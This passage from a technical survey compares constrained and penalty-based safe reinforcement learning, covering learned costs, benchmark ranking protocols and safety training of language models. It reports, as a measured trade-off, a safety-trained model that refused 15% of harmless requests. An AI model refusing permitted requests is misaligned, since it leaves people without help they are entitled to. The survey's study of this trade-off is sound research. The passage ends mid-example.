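Even the strictest limit covers only the harms that its cost function counts. Suppose a power cable lies across the detour in the example room, and the designer has assigned a cost only to the hazard. The robot tears the cable on every trip and still has a cost of 0. It meets every limit in the table of criteria above, including the one that allows no violations, because all the limits use the same cost.

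Such omissions are easy to make. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking a household robot to make toast. Few people would think to tell it not to break any plates, because a human helper would already know that.

Omissions like these lead to the objection, raised in the first section, that a cost limit only moves the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from people too, and that learned costs should transfer better to new tasks. For example, a reward for assembling widgets may be useless for assembling doodads, but the rule against hitting people applies to both. They also conjecture that separating what the agent should do from what it shouldn't makes safety easier to learn, because the algorithm has fewer possibilities to search.

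*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that existing methods for learning constraints need someone to separate the task from safety in advance, for example by supplying the task reward or collecting separate labels for the task and safety. Ordinary human preferences often mix the two.

### Learning a cost from feedback

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) tests part of the reply with a method called RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback). An evaluator watches recordings of the agent, divided into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. RLSF gives every state in a segment the segment's label, then assigns a cost of 1 to states that appear more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. To reduce the evaluator's work, it shows them only recordings with enough unfamiliar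 states.

A harmless patch of floor beside a hazard might appear in six unsafe segments and four safe ones, so RLSF would wrongly mark it as unsafe. An unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so if the labels are correct, RLSF's only errors are marking safe states as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost if the feedback covers every state.

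On 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF reached at least 80% of the performance of a Lagrangian method's best run with access to the true cost. On the hardest navigation tasks, however, it needed a label for every step, which would be laborious for people to provide.

*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) presents TraCeS, a method that infers both the cost and the cost limit from whole or partial recordings, each labeled only as safe or unsafe. It estimates the probability that an episode is safe as a product of one factor per step, each between 0 and 1. A harmless step has a factor near 1, and a step that uses up the budget has a low one. The logarithms of these factors add up like ordinary costs, so a Lagrangian method can use them.

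TraCeS is meant to keep at least 90% of episodes safe, which is a chance constraint. The erratic robot would meet it, since 97.5% of its episodes are safe. In practice, TraCeS uses a stricter constraint: the average logarithm of the model's estimated probability that an episode is safe must be at least log 0.9 ≈ −0.11. If the model gave the robot's bad episodes a 0.1% chance of being safe and the others 100%, the average would be −0.17, and the robot would fail.

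TraCeS kept the average true cost below the hidden limit of 25 on all twelve tasks. Its returns were often close to those of a Lagrangian method that used the true cost, though on the HalfCheetah running task its return was 2,373, compared with 3,008 for the Lagrangian method. A simpler model that estimated a cost and a budget directly had an average cost of 284 on one task.

The cost that TraCeS learned usually peaked just after the running total passed 25, when the correct label changed from safe to unsafe. This cost partly reflects when the budget ran out, not just the hazards, so it may be less useful in a new task than a rule like "do not strike a human".

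Learning from comparisons has a different weakness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) examines the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn judgements such as "this episode is safer than that one" into scores. The model ranks episodes well but can misjudge how much worse the bad ones are. If it gave the erratic robot's bad episodes a cost of 100 when the true cost was 1,000, the ranking would still be correct, but the estimated average would be 2.5 instead of 25.

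The proposed remedy, PbCRL, pushes the scores of unsafe episodes further above the limit. The table shows the true average cost on three navigation tasks for agents trained with Lagrangian methods.

| Task | Limit | True cost known | Bradley–Terry cost | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

With the Bradley–Terry cost, the agents met their learned limits but exceeded the real ones by 20% to 35%. In the same tests, RLSF was too cautious. On the Goal task, its cost was only 8.2, but its return was 5.8, compared with 23.4 for PbCRL. PbCRL also made the agent overcautious when it pushed the scores too far.

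These results support the claim that an algorithm can learn a usable cost from simple judgements, but they provide little evidence about forgotten hazards. Scripts with access to the true cost supplied the labels for RLSF and TraCeS, and Li and colleagues assume feedback without noise or inconsistency. A real evaluator who overlooked the cable would label the robot's trips as safe, so the learned cost would omit the cable too.

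### Do learned costs transfer better than rewards?

Chirra and colleagues tested transfer by learning a cost with a simple robot and using it to train a four-legged one. On the Goal task, the four-legged robot had a cost of 37.3, under the limit of 40, and a return of 1.20, compared with 1.45 when trained with the true cost. They changed only the robot's body, not the task, and did not compare the transferred cost with a transferred reward, so the experiment does not test the conjecture about widgets and doodads.

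*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares two approaches that learn from demonstrations by an expert who behaves safely. One learns a cost, and the other learns a correction to add to the reward.

Suppose a dangerous shortcut earns 10 points more than the safe route, and the learned correction for taking it is −12. If the shortcut earns 20 points more than the safe route in a new task, it is still 8 points ahead after the correction. A learned cost with a limit of 0 rules out the shortcut however much reward it earns. Yue and colleagues prove that reward corrections can fail in this way, whereas a transferred cost keeps the agent safe wherever the dangers in the old and new environments overlap. Learning the cost takes more data than learning the correction, and their bound on the number of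 samples is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when γ is 0.9.

This supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture well, but only for dangers that the demonstrations reveal. In Yue and colleagues' analysis, an action that the expert avoids needs a higher cost only if it would have earned more reward than the expert's choice. If the expert never had anything to gain by driving over the cable, the demonstrations give no reason to assign a cost to doing so. The agent could then drive over the cable in a new task that places a reward on the far side.

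A learned constraint can also forbid too much. Kim and colleagues explain that an algorithm that learns from a single task may forbid everything the expert did not do, which makes the constraint useless for other tasks. They therefore learn one constraint from several tasks at once, since an expert who both serves food and clears the table visits more of the kitchen. Even then, identifying the true constraint uniquely can take as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a small grid with 100 states and 4 actions.

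A constraint learned from one vehicle can also be unsuitable for another. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that under idealised conditions, learning from safe demonstrations recovers both the violations and the states from which a violation can no longer be avoided, because a safe expert never enters either. Which states are irrecoverable depends on the expert's vehicle. Near a tree, a constraint learned from a heavy truck would forbid speeds from which a car with better brakes could still stop in time, so the car would be safe but slower than necessary.

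## How do benchmarks compare constrained and unconstrained methods?

Most benchmarks fix a limit on average cost, rule out the agents that exceed it and rank the rest by return. Most of the unconstrained agents in these rankings are trained on reward alone, so the rankings contain little evidence about penalties, early termination or filters. Where researchers have included such methods, the results depend heavily on the limit, the tuning and how they counted violations.

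### Safety Gym's protocol

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in November 2019. At the time, researchers studying safe exploration used different tasks and measures, so they could not easily compare results. Safety Gym has 18 environments with a cost, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. Nine more environments have no obstacles, so researchers can check whether a robot can learn the task at all. The layout changes at random in every episode, which stops a robot from memorising one safe route.

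The protocol measures the current policy's average return and average cost per episode. It also measures the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of training steps. A run that averaged 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode would have a cost rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues used a rate instead of a total to compare runs of different lengths, but they acknowledge that a long run can average out early damage. For example, a run with 400,000 unsafe steps in its first 10 million steps and none in the next 30 million has a cost rate of 0.04 after 10 million steps and 0.01 at the end.

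Any agent over the limit ranks below every agent within it. Between two agents within the limit, one beats the other if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure. To combine environments, Ray and colleagues divide each agent's return, excess cost and cost rate by those of PPO trained on reward alone. They count a negative excess as zero, so staying under the limit in one environment cannot offset exceeding it in another.

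The table gives the averages over all 18 environments at the end of training, with a cost limit of 25 and three training runs per environment. TRPO, like PPO, trained on reward alone.

| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

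Both Lagrangian methods rank above CPO, although CPO earned more than twice their return. With the simplest robot, CPO matched PPO's return with about a third of PPO's excess cost, which some designers might accept. The Lagrangian methods stayed close to the limit everywhere but often failed to do the task. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054.

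PPO and TRPO received no information about cost, so their results are not evidence about unconstrained methods designed for safety, such as SMBPO. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a safe method is expected to have fewer violations than plain PPO, and that the baselines should match the claim. It recommends adding baselines such as constrained methods, a shield and a rule-based controller. Its list omits a well-tuned fixed penalty, which is the most direct test of whether a limit helps.

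### Three agents and three limits

Suppose that three trained agents have these results:

- Agent A has a return of 20 and a cost of 24.
- Agent B has a return of 15 and a cost of 2.
- Agent C has a return of 22 and a cost of 26.

The next table ranks them by return among the agents within the limit.

| Limit | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | B | A and C both fail | – |
| 25 | A | B | C fails |
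| 30 | C | A | B |

Each agent ranks first at one of the limits. At a limit of 25, agent C ranks below agent B, whose return is a third lower, because of a single unsafe step per episode. If the cost rates of A and B resemble their final costs, Safety Gym's own rule ranks neither above the other, because A has the better return and B the better cost rate.

Even C's failure is debatable. If PPO's cost on this task were 65, C's normalised excess would be 1/40 = 0.025, almost the same as PPO-Lagrangian's 0.026 in the first table. Ray and colleagues describe the Lagrangian methods as more or less reliably enforcing the limit.

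A designer who scores agents with a fixed penalty per unit of cost would never choose A, because C scores highest when the penalty is below about 0.29 and B scores highest above that. Using C for 95% of episodes and B for the rest would give a return of 21.65 at a cost of 24.8, so the mixture beats A even under the cost limit of 25. A benchmark that tests only single agents at one limit would still rank A first.

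Safety Gym lets the designer choose the cost limit, but many later researchers kept the limit of 25 used in its experiments. Others use different limits, even on the same tasks. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) both test agents that learn from recorded data, on the same benchmark. The first sets the limit at 10 for all tasks, while the second sets it at 5 for the driving tasks. A driving agent with a cost of 8 would therefore count as safe under the first paper's limit but unsafe under the second's.

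A single limit can also make a test uninformative. When Li and colleagues applied a limit of 20 to all their navigation and running tasks, every method's return fell to near zero on two of the navigation tasks, making the methods indistinguishable there. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests each method at three limits and averages the results. This makes the result less dependent on one limit, but an agent can exceed one of the three and still count as safe. For example, an agent whose costs are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.6 times the limits passes with an average of 0.97.

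### Safety-Gymnasium and the fate of CPO

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym in *Safety-Gymnasium*. They tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments, some with several agents. Their main table for single agents compares eight constrained methods with PPO, which again trained on reward alone. It covers 20 navigation tasks and six velocity tasks where running robots must stay below a speed limit.

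On the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost than PPO and 45% less return. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms stayed within the cost limit on these tasks, but four of the 48 results in their table exceed it. The highest is TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid, at 2.38 times the limit.

CPO looks better here than in 2019. It met the cost limit on all six velocity tasks and eight of the 20 navigation tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian met it on four velocity tasks and eight navigation tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian on five and 14. In navigation, CPO earned 67% of PPO's return on average, compared with 36% for PPO-Lagrangian. The earlier finding that Lagrangian methods enforce limits and CPO does not is therefore too simple, although CPO still exceeded the limit on most navigation tasks.

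Part of the difference may come from the code. Ji and colleagues compared their version of CPO with two others, including the one released with Safety Gym. On a task where the simplest robot presses buttons, the three versions had 1.61, 3.01 and 3.25 times the permitted cost, and their returns were 12%, 70% and 3% of PPO's. Differences this large between versions of one algorithm could easily change the result of a comparison between two algorithms.

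Dividing a method's return by PPO's is misleading when PPO learns a task badly. On one box-pushing task, RCPO earned 5.3 times PPO's return with a cost just within the limit. An agent that ignores cost should be able to earn at least as much return as one that respects a limit, so PPO had clearly not learned the task well. One such result can distort an average over many tasks.

### A fixed penalty in the same test

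Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed penalty with constrained methods in *CRAX*, a fast simulator with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times per task and level, for 500 million steps, and tested the final policy in 128 episodes with a cost limit of 25.

The fixed-penalty agent is PPO trained on the reward minus the cost, with a cost weight of 1. Among the constrained methods, FOCOPS restricts the size of each policy update, as CPO does. P3O raises a penalty weight while the cost is above the limit, and CRPO switches between raising the return and lowering the cost. The table covers all 24 combinations of task and level. A "win" means having the highest return among the methods that stay within the cost limit.

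| Method | Combinations within limit | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 12% | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| Sauté RL | 25% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| PID Lagrangian | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |

The penalty did much better than ignoring cost but worse than most of the constrained methods. However, the researchers didn't give it a cost limit. On the easiest version of the goal task, the penalty agent had a return of 27.1 and a cost of 10.2, while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. PPO-Lagrangian ranks higher because the ranking doesn't reward reducing cost below 25. On a task that limits a humanoid's speed, the penalty agent's return was 9% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, and its cost was a twelfth of PPO-Lagrangian's.

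A designer with a cost limit of 25 would lower the penalty weight on such tasks and raise it on others until the cost was close to 25. Tomilin and colleagues used the same weight on every task. They report tuning experiments for five of the other methods but none for the penalty weight. The comparison therefore tests an untuned penalty, which is fair for a designer who wants to avoid tuning but not as a test of penalties in general.

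A different penalty weight would not have fixed every failure. On the easiest box-pushing task, the penalty agent had a return of 26.9 and a cost of 150.8, while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 26.6 and a cost of 17.6. Any penalty above about 0.002 per unit of cost favours the PPO-Lagrangian policy, so that policy already scored higher on the penalty agent's objective, but the penalty agent's training failed to find it. This is evidence that an adjustable weight, which starts at zero and grows, can make learning easier as well as set the final trade-off.

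Sauté RL's poor result has a simpler explanation. Its theory calls for a very large penalty once an episode is over budget, but Tomilin and colleagues set the penalty at 1 per step. In a separate test on the goal task, raising it to 20 cut the cost from 93.6 to 12.2. This made the agent safer but useless at the task, as its return fell from 34.6 to −11.2.

Tiny differences in cost can change the count of wins. On the easiest goal task, FOCOPS had the highest return, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 exceeded the limit of 25, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a cost of 24.9. The margin of error on this task was around 5%, or more than one unit of cost. PPO's two wins are also misleading, because they came on tasks where even an agent that ignored cost stayed below the limit.

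Settings unrelated to safety can also change which method ranks higher. PPO has a clip setting that restricts how far the policy moves in one update. On the box-pushing task, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 25.3 to 81.2 and hardly changed its cost. This moved its return above that of FOCOPS, which does not use the setting and scored 50.3.

### When ending the episode caps the cost

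OmniSafe is a software library from much the same team as Safety-Gymnasium. Its results page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, includes agents trained with early termination at a cost budget of 25. The table compares three versions of PPO after 10 million training steps. Each cell gives the return, then the cost.

| Task | Reward only | Lagrangian | Early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons, fewer obstacles | 17.5 / 374 | 0.33 / 55.5 | 4.47 / 25.00 |
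| Car, goal, more obstacles | 29.9 / 194 | 1.58 / 13.8 | 6.59 / 25.00 |
| Point robot, goal, more obstacles | 25.5 / 159 | 1.98 / 41.2 | 6.09 / 25.00 |
| Ant, speed limit | 5,978 / 958 | 3,262 / 12.1 | 2,802 / 0.23 |

On the three navigation tasks, early termination had a higher return than the Lagrangian method and never exceeded the limit. However, its reported average cost was exactly 25.00, with a spread of 0.00. If no episode can cost more than 25, an average of 25 means that every episode reached 25. The simulator stopped the agents each time they had used the whole budget, so they had not learned to stay within it.

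How dangerous such an agent is depends on how long its episodes last. If it reaches 25 unsafe steps after 250 steps, a tenth of its steps are unsafe, four times the rate of an agent that spreads 25 over 1,000 steps. A simulator stops the agent automatically at that moment, but on a real robot, something would have to stop the machine safely. A cost of exactly 25 passes under Safety Gym's rule of "at most 25" but fails under CRAX's rule of "below 25".

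The ant result is more convincing because the agent with early termination kept its cost near zero, so the cap had almost no effect on the measurement. The agent also earned 86% of the Lagrangian agent's return. This is one of the clearer cases in these benchmarks of an unconstrained algorithm that learned to be safe.

Early termination caps the cost an episode can accumulate, so comparisons need a safety measure that the cap cannot distort, such as the share of episodes that end in a violation or the number of unsafe steps per 1,000 steps. Shorter episodes also leave less time to earn reward, so a low return may reflect early stops more than poor control.

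### Tests that aim for zero cost

A cost limit of 25 is the wrong test when any violation is unacceptable. In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared methods designed to bring the cost to zero. They built every method on the same algorithm, TD3, and trained each one five times on six tasks.

The study covers two filters, the safety layer and Recovery RL, and two Lagrangian methods, one of which, FAC, learns a separate multiplier for every state. It also tests its own method, USL, which trains the policy with a fixed weight on predicted cost above a small threshold, then corrects each action in up to 20 small adjustments. The table shows the percentage of steps on which the trained agents committed a violation during testing.

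| Task | TD3, reward only | Safety layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | FAC | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with speed limit | 95.34 | 12.73 | 15.10 | 27.17 | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| Balancing a pole | 12.89 | 6.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Quadrotor on a path | 48.40 | 18.79 | 6.22 | 5.77 | 6.33 | 0.17 |
| Safety Gym goal | 5.41 | 5.17 | 4.06 | 2.47 | 1.84 | 1.49 |
| Robot arm pushing | 12.56 | 6.28 | 0.66 | 6.28 | 3.48 | 0.17 |
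| Driving | 3.81 | 2.59 | 2.83 | 1.85 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Only USL reduced violations to zero (to two decimal places), and only on the pole task. It had the fewest violations on every task except driving, but its return on the Safety Gym task was 6.36, about half of the Lagrangian method's 12.28. Neither filters nor Lagrangian methods were consistently better. Recovery RL performed better than the ordinary Lagrangian method on the ant and robot arm tasks and worse on the other four.

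Zhang and colleagues gave every method only a cost of 0 or 1, so that nobody had to design a measure for each task. This made the inputs equal but put the safety layer at a disadvantage, because it relies on the information in a measured quantity, such as a position, to work best. The researchers name the errors in its linear prediction as one of the main reasons for its poor results.

In *SB-TRPO* (first released in December 2025), Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) set a cost limit of 0 on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, six of them navigation tasks with the most obstacles. They argue that a positive limit makes no sense when a violation is catastrophic. At each update, their method calculates one step that raises the return as fast as possible and another that lowers the cost as fast as possible. It mixes them so that the estimated cost reduction is at least 75% of the largest available, and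 uses the rest of the step for return. Requiring 100% would turn the method into CPO, which at a limit of 0 tends to get stuck with safe policies that do nothing useful.

The experiments compared SB-TRPO with 11 constrained methods, using five training runs of 20 million steps each. They also included two additional measures. The safety probability is the share of episodes without any violation. The safe reward is the average return after setting the return of every episode with a violation to 0. If an agent earns 10 in every episode and 30% of its episodes include a violation, its safe reward is 7. The table gives some of the results for the simplest robot on the goal task.

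| Method | Return | Cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 |

SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would meet the usual limit of 25, yet almost a third of its episodes included a violation. TRPO-Lagrangian had nearly the same average cost, but only a fifth of its episodes included a violation. CPO was the safest of the five, but it moved away from the goals, so its return was negative, while a robot that stood still would have scored about 0.

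Kanwar and colleagues conclude that SB-TRPO consistently gives the best practical balance of safety and performance. This is reasonable for most of the navigation tasks, but on a hopping robot with a speed limit, CPO and FOCOPS matched its 100% safety probability and had slightly higher returns. The researchers acknowledge that SB-TRPO does not achieve zero cost on the hardest tasks.

A limit of 0 also puts Lagrangian methods at a disadvantage. They lower λ only when the cost is below the limit, which cannot happen here because the cost is never negative. A run of accidents early in training therefore raises λ permanently, and the agent may stay too cautious afterwards. The study ran the Lagrangian methods with default settings from a library whose published tests use a limit of 25, so better tuning might have helped them. It did not test a fixed penalty or early termination, neither of which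 has this problem. Its results do not show whether a constrained method is the best choice when the aim is to avoid every violation.

### Costs that the final score leaves out

A policy can finish within the cost limit after a dangerous training run. In CRAX, P3O ended the easiest humanoid speed task with a cost of 19.3, below the limit of 25, but its average excess over the whole of training was more than 25. On the quadrotor, Zhang and colleagues' USL had violations on 5.36% of steps during training and 0.17% when tested.

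Summaries of training can also hide the worst violations. OmniSafe compares how much several methods oscillate and uses the largest violation as one measure, but its charts leave out data more than three standard deviations from the mean, where the largest violations are likely to be.

A filtered agent's cost can be many times higher with the filter off, so it matters which version the researchers tested. Zhang and colleagues come close to separating the effects of policy and filter. On the ant task, USL's full system had violations on 0.63% of steps, compared with 5.05% for a version with only the weighted cost in training and 38.87% for one with only the action corrections. They trained each version separately, though, so the results do not measure the effect of switching off the corrections in a finished agent.

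A filter or a learned risk predictor may also have been trained beforehand on data that included violations, as in the safety layer and Recovery RL. A comparison that starts counting when the main training begins omits those earlier violations, but it counts every violation by a constrained method trained from scratch.

Small samples add further uncertainty. The behaviour-regularisation paper tests each trained agent in 20 episodes. The erratic robot from the last section would have a 60% chance of completing 20 episodes without a disaster, compared with 4% for CRAX's 128 episodes. Using few training runs also adds uncertainty. Tomilin and colleagues found that the margin of error on a final score was about 40% of the score with three runs, the number used for Safety Gym, and 22% with five.

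### What a fair report should contain

A fair report would state the cost function and the limit, explain where the limit comes from, and show results at stricter and looser limits. A chart of return against cost for agents A, B and C would let readers apply their own limit, unlike a ranking at a cost limit of 25.

The baselines should include unconstrained methods designed for safety, tuned as much as the constrained methods. For a fixed penalty, researchers should train agents at several weights and report all the results. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses two weights, 1 and 1,000, which is better than one but leaves a wide gap between them. If the claim concerns a particular cost limit, researchers can choose the agent with the highest return among those that meet it. They should then measure that agent again in new episodes, because the low measured cost that got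 it chosen may be partly due to luck.

Besides the average cost, readers need the share of episodes with any violation, the cost of the worst episodes and the average episode length. For training, they also need the total number of violations, the cost rate and any violations in data collected beforehand. If the agent has a filter, the report should give results with the filter on and off, state how often it intervened and identify which version the designer means to deploy.

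Researchers should also say what each method was given, such as a model of the dynamics, examples of accidents or a hand-written test for danger. They should report the number of training runs and test episodes, the margins of error and the code they used for each baseline. With margins of error, a reader can see that costs of 24.9 and 25.1 are not meaningfully different.

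## How does the distinction apply to language models?

Developers of language models, like robot designers, can either put harmlessness into the reward or measure harm as a separate cost and limit it. Academic researchers have built and compared both kinds of system. OpenAI and Anthropic describe safety training that uses rewards, written principles and example answers, and they disclose no cost limit.

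### Training on a learned reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. An episode is usually one complete answer.

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers learn the reward from people. They begin with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on example answers, which gives a reference model, π_ref. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 2 points means that people would prefer that answer about 88% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

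E[R(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and R is the reward model's score. The KL term keeps the model close to the reference, so that it does not drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. All the methods below except OpenAI's product reward build on this objective, and their formulas leave the KL term out for brevity.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), if annotators simply pick the better answer, the reward mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, and the annotators decide the trade-off without stating it.

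### Adding rules to the reward

OpenAI tried to make the trade-off explicit while keeping a single reward. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start with a reward model that has learned only about helpfulness and add a score for following written rules:

R_total = R_help + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each w is a weight, and each φ is a number describing the answer, such as the probability that it contains a judgemental remark. Another language model estimates these probabilities.

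The rules depend on the request. For a request for criminal advice, the best answer is a short, polite refusal. A preachy refusal ranks lower, and the advice itself ranks lowest. The researchers generated four answers of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts. They then chose the weights to minimise

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 points to working instructions for a crime and 1 point to a refusal. The rules then have to favour the refusal by at least 3 points.

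Like these weights, SMBPO's penalty has to outweigh the gains from misbehaving, but SMBPO calculates its penalty from the range of rewards, whereas the weights come from examples. A harmful answer with an unusually high helpfulness score could therefore still receive a higher total reward than a harmless one. The method is unconstrained because the weights stay fixed during reinforcement learning and the algorithm never compares the rate of harmful answers with a limit.

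Mu and colleagues needed only 518 human-labelled answers to tune the grader's instructions. They compared the resulting model with one trained only for helpfulness and one that also learned from human safety ratings. The table gives the judgements of researchers on the team, who did not know which model had written each answer.

| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
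|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score, a kind of average that gives both percentages equal importance, is higher for the model trained with the rules. But a developer with a limit of 1% on unsafe answers would have to choose the model trained on human ratings, even though it refused 15% of harmless requests. That model was also safer in an automated test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where 99.8% of its answers were safe, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with the rules.

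### A separate cost model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as a CMDP. Annotators mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when the two were not separated.

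The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, C, which is meant to give harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Dai and colleagues would like C to be at most 0 for every answer, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They therefore limit the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

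A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, rising and falling with the measured cost as it does for robots.

The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the final model as much more helpful. These gains cannot all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round included new human labels and new reward and cost models, and from the second round the team also trained on prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

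Dai and colleagues isolated the multiplier's effect better in a separate experiment, training models on R − νC with seven fixed weights ν from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with those of the original model. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF on the two combined.

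This is a fairer test of fixed penalties than CRAX's, which tried only one weight. But no policy can beat a perfectly trained fixed-penalty policy on both reward and cost, so Safe RLHF's advantage must have another explanation. An adjustable weight may make training easier, as it seemed to in CRAX's box-pushing task, or GPT-4's judgements may differ from the scores the models trained on.

### A fixed penalty above a threshold

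Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight λ and maximise

E[R(x, y)] − λ·max(0, E[C(x, y)] − d)

This is an exact penalty on the average cost, so the method is constrained even though λ never changes. When the average cost is at or below the threshold d, training optimizes only for helpfulness.

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem. According to it, if every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, the best policy exceeds the threshold by at most ε when λ is at least R_max/ε. The proof assumes that the best feasible policy has a return of at least 0, which isn't guaranteed if rewards can be negative. Without that assumption, λ has to be at least 2R_max/ε.

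Even the corrected bound may be too loose to be useful in practice. The cost model's scores lie between 0 and 1, and the team treats 0.5 as the line between safe and unsafe. With the threshold d set at 0.5, the average cost can exceed it by at most 0.5. If rewards ranged from −10 to 10, the bound would therefore be informative only for λ above 40. At the largest λ in the team's ablation, 30, every answer scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. In theory, a large λ should not cause this, because the penalty disappears below the threshold. The drop in helpfulness probably arises in training, where a batch slightly over the threshold triggers a strong push against cost.

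Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model. They argue that Safe RLHF's version can mark harmless answers as harmful because it is trained on comparisons between answers as well as on safety labels. Five answers to a prompt provide only five labels but ten comparisons. If a harmless answer is repeatedly judged less safe than others, the comparisons can push its cost above zero, which marks it as harmful. The new cost model is trained only on labels, using 2,500 examples. Some of these are harmless answers that contain alarming words, such as a reply about picking locks for a novel.

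In a test on 1,000 labelled answers, the old cost model wrongly flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones, and its overall accuracy was 58%. Dai and colleagues had measured accuracies of 85% to 96% for their cost models. Such a large gap suggests the two teams used different versions, data or thresholds, so the 58% figure may overstate the problem.

Human judges compared answers from the complete method and Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They found the new model's answer more harmless on 677 prompts and less harmless on 455, with 40 ties. On 120 jailbreak prompts, written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, the new cost model scored 106 of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. This scoring may have favoured the new model, which was trained with the same cost model.

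A smaller experiment separates the cost model from the penalty. The table shows the percentage of answers that human evaluators judged safe.

| Cost model | Adjustable multiplier | Fixed penalty above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| From Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| New | 75.3% | 93.6% |

Replacing the multiplier with the fixed penalty added 6 points with the old cost model and 18 with the new one. Changing the cost model added 11 points with the multiplier and 23 with the fixed penalty. The cost model therefore mattered more, although the test prompts came from the same collection as its training data. These results show that enforcing a limit does not require a multiplier, but they do not support dropping the limit, because both penalties use a limit.

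### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

Both methods limit an average over all prompts. Suppose a model's answers have a cost of −1 on 90% of prompts and +5 on the other 10%. The average is

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4

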